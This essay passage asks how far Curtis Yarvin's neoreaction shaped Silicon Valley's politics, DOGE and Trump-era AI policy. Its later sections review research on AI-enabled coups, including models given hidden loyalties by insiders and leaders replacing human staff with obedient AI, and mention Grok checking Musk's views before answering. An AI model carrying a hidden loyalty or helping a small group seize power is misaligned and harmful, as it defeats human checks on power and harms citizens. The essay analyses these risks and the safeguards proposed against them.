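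Barba-Kay calls the evidence that anyone in the Trump administration has tried to carry out Yarvin's programme "scant and exaggerated". But he thinks some of the people now making policy have picked up Yarvin's style, which treats opponents as beyond persuasion. One of his examples is "The Flight 93 Election", the 2016 essay in which Michael Anton compared voting for Trump to charging the cockpit of a hijacked plane. Barba-Kay thinks the essay closely follows the pattern of Yarvin's blog, whether or not Anton took it from there directly. This kind of influence could do serious damage, because elections depend on the losers finding the winners tolerable. It is also hard to trace, since plenty of people who have never read Yarvin argue the same way.

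Compact's review of Durán's book asks how ideas he considers so poor could have served as a working blueprint. Durán says *The Sovereign Individual* has "zero academic merit", yet he writes that the hopes and fears Thiel took from it "have largely come to pass". He also ridicules Srinivasan's network state and then says the United States has come to resemble one. Durán could reply that a plan needs money and determination more than scholarly merit, and that bad theories have guided governments before. That answers only part of the objection. The central prediction of *The Sovereign Individual* was that large states would break up, and they have not, so it is hard to see which blueprint anyone was following. Compact also dismisses Thiel's importance because he stayed out of the 2024 campaign, which is less convincing, since he did press Trump to choose Vance.

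In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared Trump's second administration with sixteen features that Yarvin, in his early blog, had treated as essential to a good autocracy or to the movement that would bring it about. They included a board able to dismiss the ruler, a stable royal dynasty and supporters who feel no anger at the other side. By Alexander's count, the administration had none of the sixteen. If he is right, it is not carrying out the plan in Yarvin's early blog. Critics can reasonably find this more worrying, because an autocracy without Yarvin's safeguards is more dangerous than one with them.

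Beauchamp accepts that Yarvin influenced Vance, Thiel and Musk, but calls his work "political theory as vaporware", after software that a company announces but never delivers. Yarvin argues that companies such as Apple are little monarchies and that their products show how well monarchy works. Drezner replies that Yarvin is looking only at the successes, since most start-ups close within ten years. Both critics may be right about the quality of the ideas, but people often act on bad arguments. The vagueness of Yarvin's doctrine also makes its influence harder to disprove, because almost any use of executive power can be made to fit it.

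The Bulwark gives the best answer to the sceptics, while conceding most of their case. It doubts that Yarvin has "real, specific influence" and notes that he had not met Musk by January 2025. But it argues that he gave technology investors a "permission structure", a set of justifications that lets people change their views and behaviour. An investor who had always trusted scientific experts could conclude from the theory of the Cathedral that they were serving their own power. One who was uneasy about Trump's contempt for legal limits could be reassured by the argument that every well-run company has a single boss. On this account, even if Read is right about Thiel's motives, Yarvin would still matter because he made it respectable for others to act on similar motives.

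The permission argument is true only if some people were hesitating until Yarvin reassured them. Researchers could test this by comparing investors with similar holdings to see whether those who read Yarvin moved towards Trump earlier or further than those who did not. Nobody seems to have done this, so the argument remains plausible but untested.

### Money and regulation

Jacob Silverman's book *Gilded Rage*, which Compact reviews alongside Durán's, traces the motive to interest rates. Rates were close to zero for most of the 2010s, and investors who could earn almost nothing on bonds poured money into venture capital. Low rates also make distant profits more valuable. At zero interest, $100 due in ten years is worth $100 today, but at 5 percent it is worth about $61. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to above 5 percent between March 2022 and July 2023, which hurt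 companies whose profits all lay in the future. Silverman argues that the industry then had to get from government what it could no longer get from investors and customers, and that Trump would give it almost anything "for a fee".

Meanwhile, the Biden administration looked likely to cost tech companies and their investors money. Its securities regulator sued Coinbase. Its competition officials challenged large mergers, which worried venture capitalists because they often make money by selling start-ups to bigger companies. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. He also proposed a minimum tax on the very rich that would count gains on assets they had not yet sold. When Andreessen explained in July 2024 why he was backing Trump, he called that tax proposal the final straw.

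The donation records fit this explanation fairly well. In 2016 the industry's employees gave Clinton $60 for every dollar they gave Trump, according to Compact. In 2024 Fairshake, a campaign fund largely financed by Coinbase, Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto company Ripple, spent more than $130 million on congressional races and supported friendly candidates from both parties. That makes sense for a group seeking favourable crypto laws, whereas a group hoping to end democracy would have had little reason to do it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. Because the election was already over, the donation looks more like an attempt to buy goodwill than support for a cause.

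In 2017, the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein surveyed about 600 technology founders and executives, only 8 percent of whom had voted for Trump. Most supported redistribution, free trade and socially liberal policies, as Democrats tend to, but opposed regulation, as Republicans tend to. So technology leaders disliked regulation while they were still voting for Democrats, and long before most of them could have read about Yarvin in the press. Once Democrats started regulating their companies, some of them could have turned away from the party without adopting a new philosophy. However, the three researchers traced these views partly to predispositions that technology entrepreneurs share. If they are right, business interests alone don't explain the industry's politics.

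People with similar financial interests also made different choices. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla both had large stakes in AI and backed Kamala Harris. Those interests can explain why many investors found Trump attractive, but not why Andreessen chose him and Khosla did not. Personal conviction must account for some of the difference, though it need not have come from Yarvin.

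### David Sacks and federal AI policy

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who worked with Thiel and Musk at PayPal, became Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes the policy Sacks helped build as one of moving fast, removing regulatory barriers and treating China, rather than catastrophic risk, as the main threat.

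The industry got much of what it wanted. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, and in July 2025 he signed a law that gave stablecoins, cryptocurrencies pegged to the dollar, a legal framework that crypto companies had lobbied for. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, but Trump later ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In May 2026 the White House was so alarmed by the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model that it considered reviewing new models for 90 days before release. Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was too long a delay in AI and would help China.

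Sacks also had investments in the industries he advised on. The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on government, accuses him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of steering AI policy to benefit industry while holding extensive AI and crypto investments. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. He could stay at his firm, Craft Ventures, because he was a "special government employee", a temporary status limited to 130 days of work in a year. Senator Warren's office (2025) calculated that he would have passed the limit on July 25 if he had worked every business day. Craft replied that he divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under it, and the White House counted only the days he worked as czar.

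Sacks denies any self-dealing. He sold most of his crypto holdings and some of his AI holdings, and the White House gave him ethics waivers for the rest. His spokeswoman said the job had cost him money, which may well be true. But a waiver makes a conflict of interest lawful without removing it, and an investor with hundreds of technology holdings gains from light regulation even if he never favours a particular company.

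He left the post in March 2026, saying he had "used up" his days (DL News, *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down*). He now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, whose members include Andreessen and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Basu describes him as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to Trump. In October Trump named Jay Clayton AI czar; Clayton also heads a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Bolt, 2026, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*). The White House counters that Trump listens to many experts and that his openness to technology leaders has widened America's lead.

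This record can be explained without Yarvin. Sacks's programme is for a government that interferes less with AI companies, whereas Yarvin wants a ruler who can interfere with anyone. The two motives are usually hard to tell apart, because a president who sweeps away rules pleases both camps, but in June 2026 they could be distinguished. Trump had imposed export controls on Anthropic, and his government had managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model, both without a settled legal framework. A believer in rule by a chief executive should have approved. But *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier AI companies told Politico these improvised interventions were worse than anything Biden had proposed, and asked for formal rules. They evidently wanted predictable law once the president's discretion was working against them.

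By December, the leading labs were asking for much more than predictability. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. Sacks, who speaks more for investors than for the labs, has opposed such limits, so the industry does not have a single interest in AI policy.

### After the midterms

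If the interest explanation is right, people who joined Trump for access should drift away as he loses power. Some did so within days of the Democratic victory in November 2026. In one interview, Alex Karp of Palantir described himself as progressive eight times and said he had been a Democrat his "whole life" (Passantino, 2026, *Big Tech’s Left Turn*). In 2024 he had given $1 million to MAGA Inc., a fund supporting Trump (Zhang, 2026, *Alex Karp Says Palantir Is “Progressive” Now, Months After Fascist Manifesto*). In the spring of 2026 he had told CNBC that AI would reduce the power of highly educated, often female voters who mostly vote Democrat, and benefit working-class men.

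Convenience does not fully explain this conversion. Karp called himself a man of the left long before Trump, and Compact notes that this helped Palantir sell to officials of different parties. His stated views have changed more than his business, which needs government contracts whoever wins. Meta parted with Joel Kaplan, the Republican who managed its relations with Trump, in late October, when polls already pointed to a Democratic win. Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's finding that other technology leaders were planning a change of strategy.

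Musk fits the pattern less well. He spent nearly half a billion dollars trying to keep Republicans in power. He deleted his election-day call to "Vote red", but a month later he was musing about monarchy on a podcast. His companies depend heavily on federal contracts, so the spending could be self-interest, but if he were thinking only of those contracts, he would not have talked about monarchy in public.

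Parts of Trump's movement now want his alliance with the technology industry to end. *MAGA figures hope Jensen Huang's spy scandal finally breaks Trump's embrace* (Curi, 2026) describes conservatives using the affair between Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and an alleged Chinese spy to pull Trump away from the industry. These conservatives also see the midterms as proof that voters across the political spectrum think Silicon Valley is too powerful. If Trump's movement and the technology industry shared a plan to replace democracy, they ought to be more united.

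Durán and Slobodian could accept all of that and still worry, because a company doesn't need a theory of government to gain too much power over one. Investors could fund a campaign, their colleagues could then write the industry's rules, and part of the resulting profits could fund the next campaign. Each round would make it harder for voters to change the rules. Sacks has endorsed a midterm operation of more than $100 million, intended partly to punish candidates who favour tougher AI regulation. Compact expects the technology industry's ties to Trump to fade but its merger with the state to last, with contracts, subsidies and little accountability to the public. But the 2026 campaign also showed that money has limits, because voters punished the policies the industry had paid to protect. The Post credited the Democrats' gains partly to anger about data centres and fear of AI.

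### Rationalists and guilt by association

Complaints of guilt by association most often concern the rationalists. Many people who work on AI safety, including some at the leading labs, came to the subject through this community. If neoreaction had taken hold there, it could reach the people who build AI as well as those who fund it.

The two groups did have contact. According to The Bulwark, Yarvin began as a "prolific commenter" on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote before he founded the forum LessWrong in 2009. Michael Anissimov, whom Barba-Kay counts among the neoreactionary writers, had handled publicity for Yudkowsky's research institute, and Thiel was an early donor to it. But Yudkowsky has firmly rejected neoreaction.

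In March 2013, Alexander, one of the community's most widely read bloggers, published a long summary of neoreactionary thought that made the case as persuasively as he could. In October he replied to it with "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ", which checks the movement's claims one by one against history. For example, he answered the claim that traditional monarchies were stable and orderly by pointing to their wars of succession and revolts. The FAQ remains one of the most thorough replies to Yarvin's early work, and it appeared years before most newspapers had noticed him.

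Surveys suggest that few of his readers were converted. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 28 of 3,060 respondents (0.9 percent) identified as neoreactionary. The respondents chose to take part, and some sympathisers may have avoided the label, but even several times that number would be a small minority. The number of adherents does not measure influence, though. Neoreaction was always a tiny movement, and its critics worry more about who reads it than how many people join.

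Critics also cite emails that Alexander sent in 2014 to Topher Brennan, another blogger, who published them in 2021. Alexander wrote that neoreactionaries produced a lot of rubbish with some valuable insights in it, and that claims about inherited differences between human groups were probably partly correct. He asked Brennan not to tell anyone. The emails show that he was more sympathetic in private than the FAQ suggested, which matters on this subject. They don't show that he wanted to replace democracy, and he has since said publicly that he enjoyed Yarvin's blog in 2013, disagreed with it, and hoped others would keep its good parts and discard the rest.

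A more moderate criticism is harder to dismiss. A community that prides itself on hearing out any argument will give extreme ones an audience they might not find elsewhere. Alexander's summary was also far easier to read than Yarvin's own posts, and some people probably first learned about neoreaction through him and never read the rebuttal.

By 2026, however, many people with roots in rationalism opposed the tech right on AI politics. Basu reports that after a former Anthropic researcher's safety warnings spread through Washington in September, Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, spent much of an episode portraying the reaction as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Some members of the two camps once commented on the same blog, but that is a poor reason to treat them as one movement.

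Thiel and Vance have a weaker claim to the same defence, because Thiel funded Yarvin's company and Vance cited him with approval.

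## Did DOGE carry out Yarvin's plan, and does AI make such plans easier?

Funding and citing Yarvin would matter most if someone had then governed by his advice, and DOGE is the most likely case. Trump created it on his first day back in office by renaming a White House technology office, and Musk led it until the end of May 2025. Four years before DOGE began, Yarvin had imagined something like it in a story that The Bulwark retells. A monarch who runs "not one but two groundbreaking companies" takes over a failing state with a crew of West Coast engineers who know nothing about government.

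### DOGE and RAGE compared

DOGE's approach and Yarvin's plan look most alike in how they proposed to get civil servants to leave. Yarvin wrote in 2008 that nine out of ten would accept a chance to retire on full pay. In January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) offered federal employees paid leave until the end of September if they agreed to resign. Those eight months' pay were a much less generous offer than the one Yarvin had in mind. About 129,000 people at 22 large agencies, roughly one in eighteen of their staff, left this way during the year, according to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The idea also had a more immediate source. OPM's email had the same subject line, "Fork in the Road", that Musk had used in 2022 when he told Twitter's employees to commit to "hardcore" work or leave.

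RAGE called for removing all government employees, and DOGE fell far short of that. About 378,000 people left the 22 agencies in 2025 and 127,000 joined, and the workforce shrank by nearly 256,000, or 11 percent. The Department of Education lost 46 percent of its staff, while Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law, lost less than 1 percent. USAID, the foreign aid agency, went from 4,895 employees to 258. Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* calls the overall cut the largest since the 1990s. Bill Clinton's administration cut several hundred thousand jobs that decade, partly through buyouts that Congress had authorised, and few people called it regime change, so the number of jobs lost can't by itself show whether DOGE carried out Yarvin's plan.

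Formal layoffs were a small part of the total, and the counts differ. GAO counted about 6,300, excluding USAID. The Partnership for Public Service found 10,436, more than three-quarters of them at USAID and the health department, and says that layoffs had not exceeded 300 a year in the previous decade. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce's Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025) reports OPM's own count as 17,000. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that the overwhelming majority of departures were voluntary. But Federal Worker Rights (2025), a site critical of the administration, says that the email offering paid leave also warned that most agencies would probably shrink through layoffs. People who resigned after reading that warning did not choose freely in the ordinary sense, though some would have retired anyway.

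Yarvin's plan and DOGE differ more sharply in legal authority. Yarvin's ruler takes all the power at once, while DOGE worked through executive orders and OPM guidance, both of which opponents challenged in court. Two federal judges ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate probationary employees they had dismissed, and another paused large-scale layoffs, but higher courts suspended all three orders. In September 2025, one of the judges ruled that OPM had no authority to tell other agencies to fire their probationary staff. When the administration began new layoffs during the October government shutdown, a court halted them. Congress then cancelled them and barred most others until the end of January 2026.

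In these cases the government appealed. It did not follow Vance's earlier advice to tell a judge to enforce his own ruling, and it had little reason to, since it was winning most of its appeals. It won a larger victory in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a cause. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the decision overruled a precedent from 1935. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that on the same day the Court ruled against Trump over a Federal Reserve official he had fired without letting her argue her case. The president's power over the executive branch has grown a good deal, but judges are still deciding how far it goes.

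Yarvin wanted to replace the old government with a new one, but DOGE didn't build one. New hiring went mostly to defence, veterans' care and homeland security. The Social Security Administration lost more than 8,000 people and hired 91. Elsewhere, the remaining staff or software took over the work, or it wasn't done.

DOGE also measured its success by money saved, which was never RAGE's aim. Musk had promised savings of $2 trillion. DOGE claims $215 billion, and its website itemises about half of that, in cancelled contracts, grants and leases. In *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), GAO reported that it could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96 percent of its savings on grants. One entry lists $1.7 billion in savings from a military health contract that nobody had ended or reduced. Government commitments under contracts, grants and leases rose from $1.97 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year to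 $2.04 trillion in 2025.

Any savings must be weighed against the $6.7 billion the government spent on paid leave for people who took the resignation offer (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Thanks to DOGE, Federal Employees Got Paid Billions to Not Work*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a Partnership for Public Service estimate that DOGE and related cuts cost the economy more than $165 billion. That figure includes the lost benefits of cancelled grants, so it cannot be compared directly with budget savings.

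DOGE faded out before its official end. Kupor said in November 2025 that it "doesn't exist" as a central body, although two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that it was still at work. ClearanceJobs quotes him as adding that agencies, OPM and the White House budget office would "institutionalize" its changes. The temporary organisation expired on schedule on July 4, 2026. Russell Vought, the budget director, told a congressional hearing that he planned no closing report, according to E&E News. The regime that RAGE was meant to remove remained, with fewer staff, and four months later the president's party lost an election.

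### Whose idea was it?

The best evidence that Yarvin influenced DOGE comes from two people who advised it and spoke anonymously to the Washington Post. In *Curtis Yarvin helped inspire DOGE. Now he scorns it*, Jamison and Dwoskin quote one adviser as saying that Yarvin had offered "the most crisp articulation" of what DOGE wanted to achieve. The adviser said the point was to "lessen the power of the cathedral", which he or she described as an alliance of media, universities and government. Durán, in The Nerd Reich, took the story as confirmation that Yarvin had inspired DOGE.

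It does confirm that some people inside DOGE understood their work in Yarvin's terms. But he may have crisply articulated something they already wanted. One of the same advisers said that Musk, Sacks, Vance and Trump had not sat down at dinner and decided to carry out Yarvin's ideas. The Post consulted two scholars, who disagreed about how much influence Yarvin had. Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard who has debated Yarvin, saw "no question" that his work was a blueprint. Joshua Tait thought that DOGE would probably have existed without Yarvin, but that Yarvin bears some responsibility because he spent years building a justification for it.

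Tait's view fits the record better, because the older conservative campaign that Max Read pointed to had its own legal theory and plans. Lawyers in Ronald Reagan's Justice Department developed the unitary executive theory, which holds that the Constitution gives the president all executive power and therefore control over everyone who exercises it. In October 2020 Trump signed an order known as Schedule F, which would have made it easier to fire civil servants who work on policy. Biden revoked it. Project 2025 called for its return, and Trump restored it under another name on his first day back in office. Vought, who has said he wanted federal employees "in trauma", wrote Project 2025's chapter on the president's office. Donald Devine, who had run OPM for Reagan, helped write the one on personnel.

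They share the theory of a unitary executive with Yarvin, but he removes its limits. Under the theory, a president still has to obey statutes and court judgments, and voters can replace him after four years. In the conservative commentary *Trump v. Slaughter*, Smith (2026) stresses that the Supreme Court's ruling gives power to "any president", which would include a Democrat. Yarvin, however, wrote in a 2022 essay quoted by The Bulwark, "The courts may have any opinion they like."

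DOGE went beyond the conservative plan in one case. Project 2025 proposed to shrink and redirect USAID, but DOGE all but abolished it. This comes close to passing Read's test, which requires an act that other conservatives would not have committed. The link to Yarvin is still uncertain. Musk had publicly called USAID a "criminal organization", and he had dismissed about half of Twitter's staff within days of buying the company. His habits as an owner explain the speed and contempt with which DOGE dismantled USAID at least as well as Yarvin's theory of monarchy does.

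Yarvin thought DOGE was a failure. He told the Post that it resembled an orchestra of chimpanzees attempting Wagner, and that it was both too aggressive and not aggressive enough. He would have given scientists more money with less paperwork to win their loyalty, but the administration froze their grants and made enemies of them. In March 2025 he gave the administration a C-minus and wrote that its more experienced officials had "no plan and no endgame", according to emptywheel's *Yarvin On Trump And His Henchmen*. But he praised the conversion of the old technology office into DOGE as a model for repurposing government machinery. His summary in the New Yorker was a "vibes coup", as quoted in Werd I/O's *Curtis Yarvin’s Plot Against America*.

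Yarvin had an obvious motive to disown an unpopular project, and Allen doubts that he describes even his own views reliably. But anyone can check his main complaint, that DOGE had no design for a government to replace the one it was cutting.

### The belief that AI would do the work

Political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi offer another explanation in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They argue that speculation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, helped inspire DOGE. If a bureaucracy exists to carry out the leader's orders, and machines will soon do that better, then firing experts without replacing them looks like early preparation. Shortly after the 2024 election, one of the two asked a person close to DOGE whether mass firings would harm national security. The person said it was a non-issue, because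 AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway.

One conversation is weak evidence, and Farrell and Shalizi say that the cuts had many overlapping causes. Their other examples show that people were at least discussing the idea. Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote a 2025 paper on AGI and the state, has written enthusiastically about "DOGEmaxing", which means letting software take over the state's work while private forms of governance move in. Dean Ball, who later drafted most of the administration's AI Action Plan, predicted that a manager would say "jump" and millions of AI agents would ask how high. He noted "with interest" that this technology was arriving just as Republicans were advancing the unitary executive theory.

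In a companion post, Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell traces some of this talk to effective accelerationism and to Nick Land, whose word "machinic" recurs in it. He adds that he would be startled to learn that Vought reads neoreactionary manifestos online. It seems fair to say that Vought's camp supplied the legal plan and Musk the method, while the expectation of AGI gave a reason not to worry about who would do the work afterwards. Neoreaction had a minor influence on that expectation and gave some of the staff a vocabulary.

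Farrell and Shalizi also think the expectation was wrong. Officials constantly weigh goals that have no common measure, such as a war effort against civilian needs, and no algorithm can find the correct balance because there isn't one. Colleagues also adjust to each other in ways that nobody at the top did or could order. An AI told to "implement the programme" would have to settle political questions that the programme left open. This objection applies however capable the models are. Some of Farrell and Shalizi's other doubts, about whether language models can reason reliably over long tasks, are quickly becoming outdated as agents take on longer work.

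DOGE's failures are poor evidence about what AI can do in government. Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* points out that the same tools could have sped up decisions on disability benefits or translated public services for people who don't speak English. Farrell distinguishes some reformers, who want technology that helps officials respond better to the public, from DOGE, which wanted officials, or their software, to respond to the people at the top.

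### Ruling without many helpers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought ask what happens if that second wish comes true. Their argument starts from the fact that no ruler has ever been able to seize or hold a country alone. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to process them, and engineers have to keep the power on, and any of them can refuse, stall or leak. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament moved slowly, and enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down within hours. If AI could do the work of those soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

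Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him, and defend each step as a way to improve efficiency. Someone inside an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its models. That loyalty would spread as other institutions adopted the models, and might pass to later models that they help train. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan better than everyone else. An elected leader might use any of these methods to dismantle checks on his power gradually, without a military coup.

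To block these routes, developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Outside auditors would inspect models and their training data for hidden loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person could direct enough of it to take over. Legislatures and courts would also get access to strong AI systems, so that the executive was not the only branch with them. Most of these safeguards have to be in place early, because a leader who already has an obedient AI workforce has little reason to accept limits on it.

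*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, raises a similar worry that doesn't depend on anyone plotting. Governments have listened to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, labour and military service. If AI supplies all of these, governments have less reason to listen, even where everyone obeys the law. In their paper, Hammond, Justin Bullock and Séb Krier likewise accept that a state run largely by AI could become harder to understand and less free.

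Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI gives rulers dependable control. Chinese officials have long falsified statistics to please their superiors, and they could learn to feed flattering documents to a model that reports on them. Repression also deprives rulers of the data they need to predict a revolt, because people are afraid to protest. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI-run autocracy would govern well, but weaker reasons to think it would fall. In Maoist China, one of their own examples, inflated harvest figures led the state to seize so much grain that more than 30 million people starved, yet the Communist Party kept power throughout.

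The harder objection to answer is that AI may not be capable enough. Replacing clerks is much easier than replacing an army, and a leader who replaced only some of these people would depend on both unreliable machines and resentful humans. Nobody has tested the full argument, because no government has handed AI most of its coercive work. But AI only has to be good enough that refusals by human staff stop mattering in the particular offices a leader has to control, which doesn't require AGI of the kind Farrell and Shalizi mock.

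### What the lab leaders say and do

The heads of the leading AI companies talk about concentrated power far more than Yarvin's readers do, mostly as a danger. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared that Google's DeepMind would dominate AI. Two years later he sought control of OpenAI. His co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman warned him, in an email that became public through his later lawsuit, that the structure he wanted would let him become a dictator through AGI if he chose. In 2025 he told Tesla's investors that he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" without strong influence over the company. That July, users noticed that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was looking up Musk's opinions before it answered contentious questions, a small example of a model's answers being shaped by its owner's views. xAI then changed Grok's instructions.

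Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that superintelligence should not be too concentrated with any person, company or country. In 2023 he had told an interviewer it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board did so that November, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. The staff's revolt was a check on the board, but it showed that the formal check on Altman didn't work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has long favoured international cooperation on AGI. In February 2025 he co-wrote the post in which Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms, arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

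Dario Amodei of Anthropic has gone furthest in naming companies like his own as a risk. In its January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models, Anthropic argues that power grabs have needed many people's help, so Claude should see itself as one of those helpers and refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This is nearly the same as the first safeguard on Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's list. Its weakness is that Anthropic writes the document, trains the models and can make exceptions for specialised ones, so outsiders need some way to check what it does.

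The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested a related commitment. Anthropic, which already supplied Claude for classified work, wanted assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI quickly announced an agreement for classified work, which Altman said contained similar limits. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld another 2–1. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

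Both sides had a democratic argument. An elected government can reasonably object to a private company deciding what its army may do, and a supplier with hidden influence over military AI is the second danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. But an elected government could use surveillance of citizens to avoid being held accountable by voters, and a supplier that won't help is one of the few obstacles left once software has replaced the officials who might have refused. Anthropic lost business over its position, which makes its stated concern more credible than if it had only published a manifesto.

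Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes giving the government more power over labs, including the power to block risky training, along with outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. These measures would make it harder for a lab to build a secret loyalty into its models or keep its strongest system to itself. They would do less to stop a president from abusing the power to block training, and Anthropic has just learned how an administration can treat a company it dislikes. Much would depend on whether the evaluators and the courts could act independently of the White House.

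If capability is the main danger, rulers have less need for ideology. They have needed doctrines to recruit and reassure the people who serve them, and a leader with obedient machines has fewer people to reassure. It would then matter less how many young staffers had read Yarvin and more what the few people in charge believed, since fewer others could slow them down. A leader with no theory could also do the same harm out of ambition or fear of losing office.

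Doctrine would also still determine which safeguards survive. Someone who thinks that everyone in the executive branch must do what the president says would see a model that refuses an order as defective. In Washington, that judgement is most likely to come from the unitary executive theory, which has far more support among judges and officials than neocameralism ever had.
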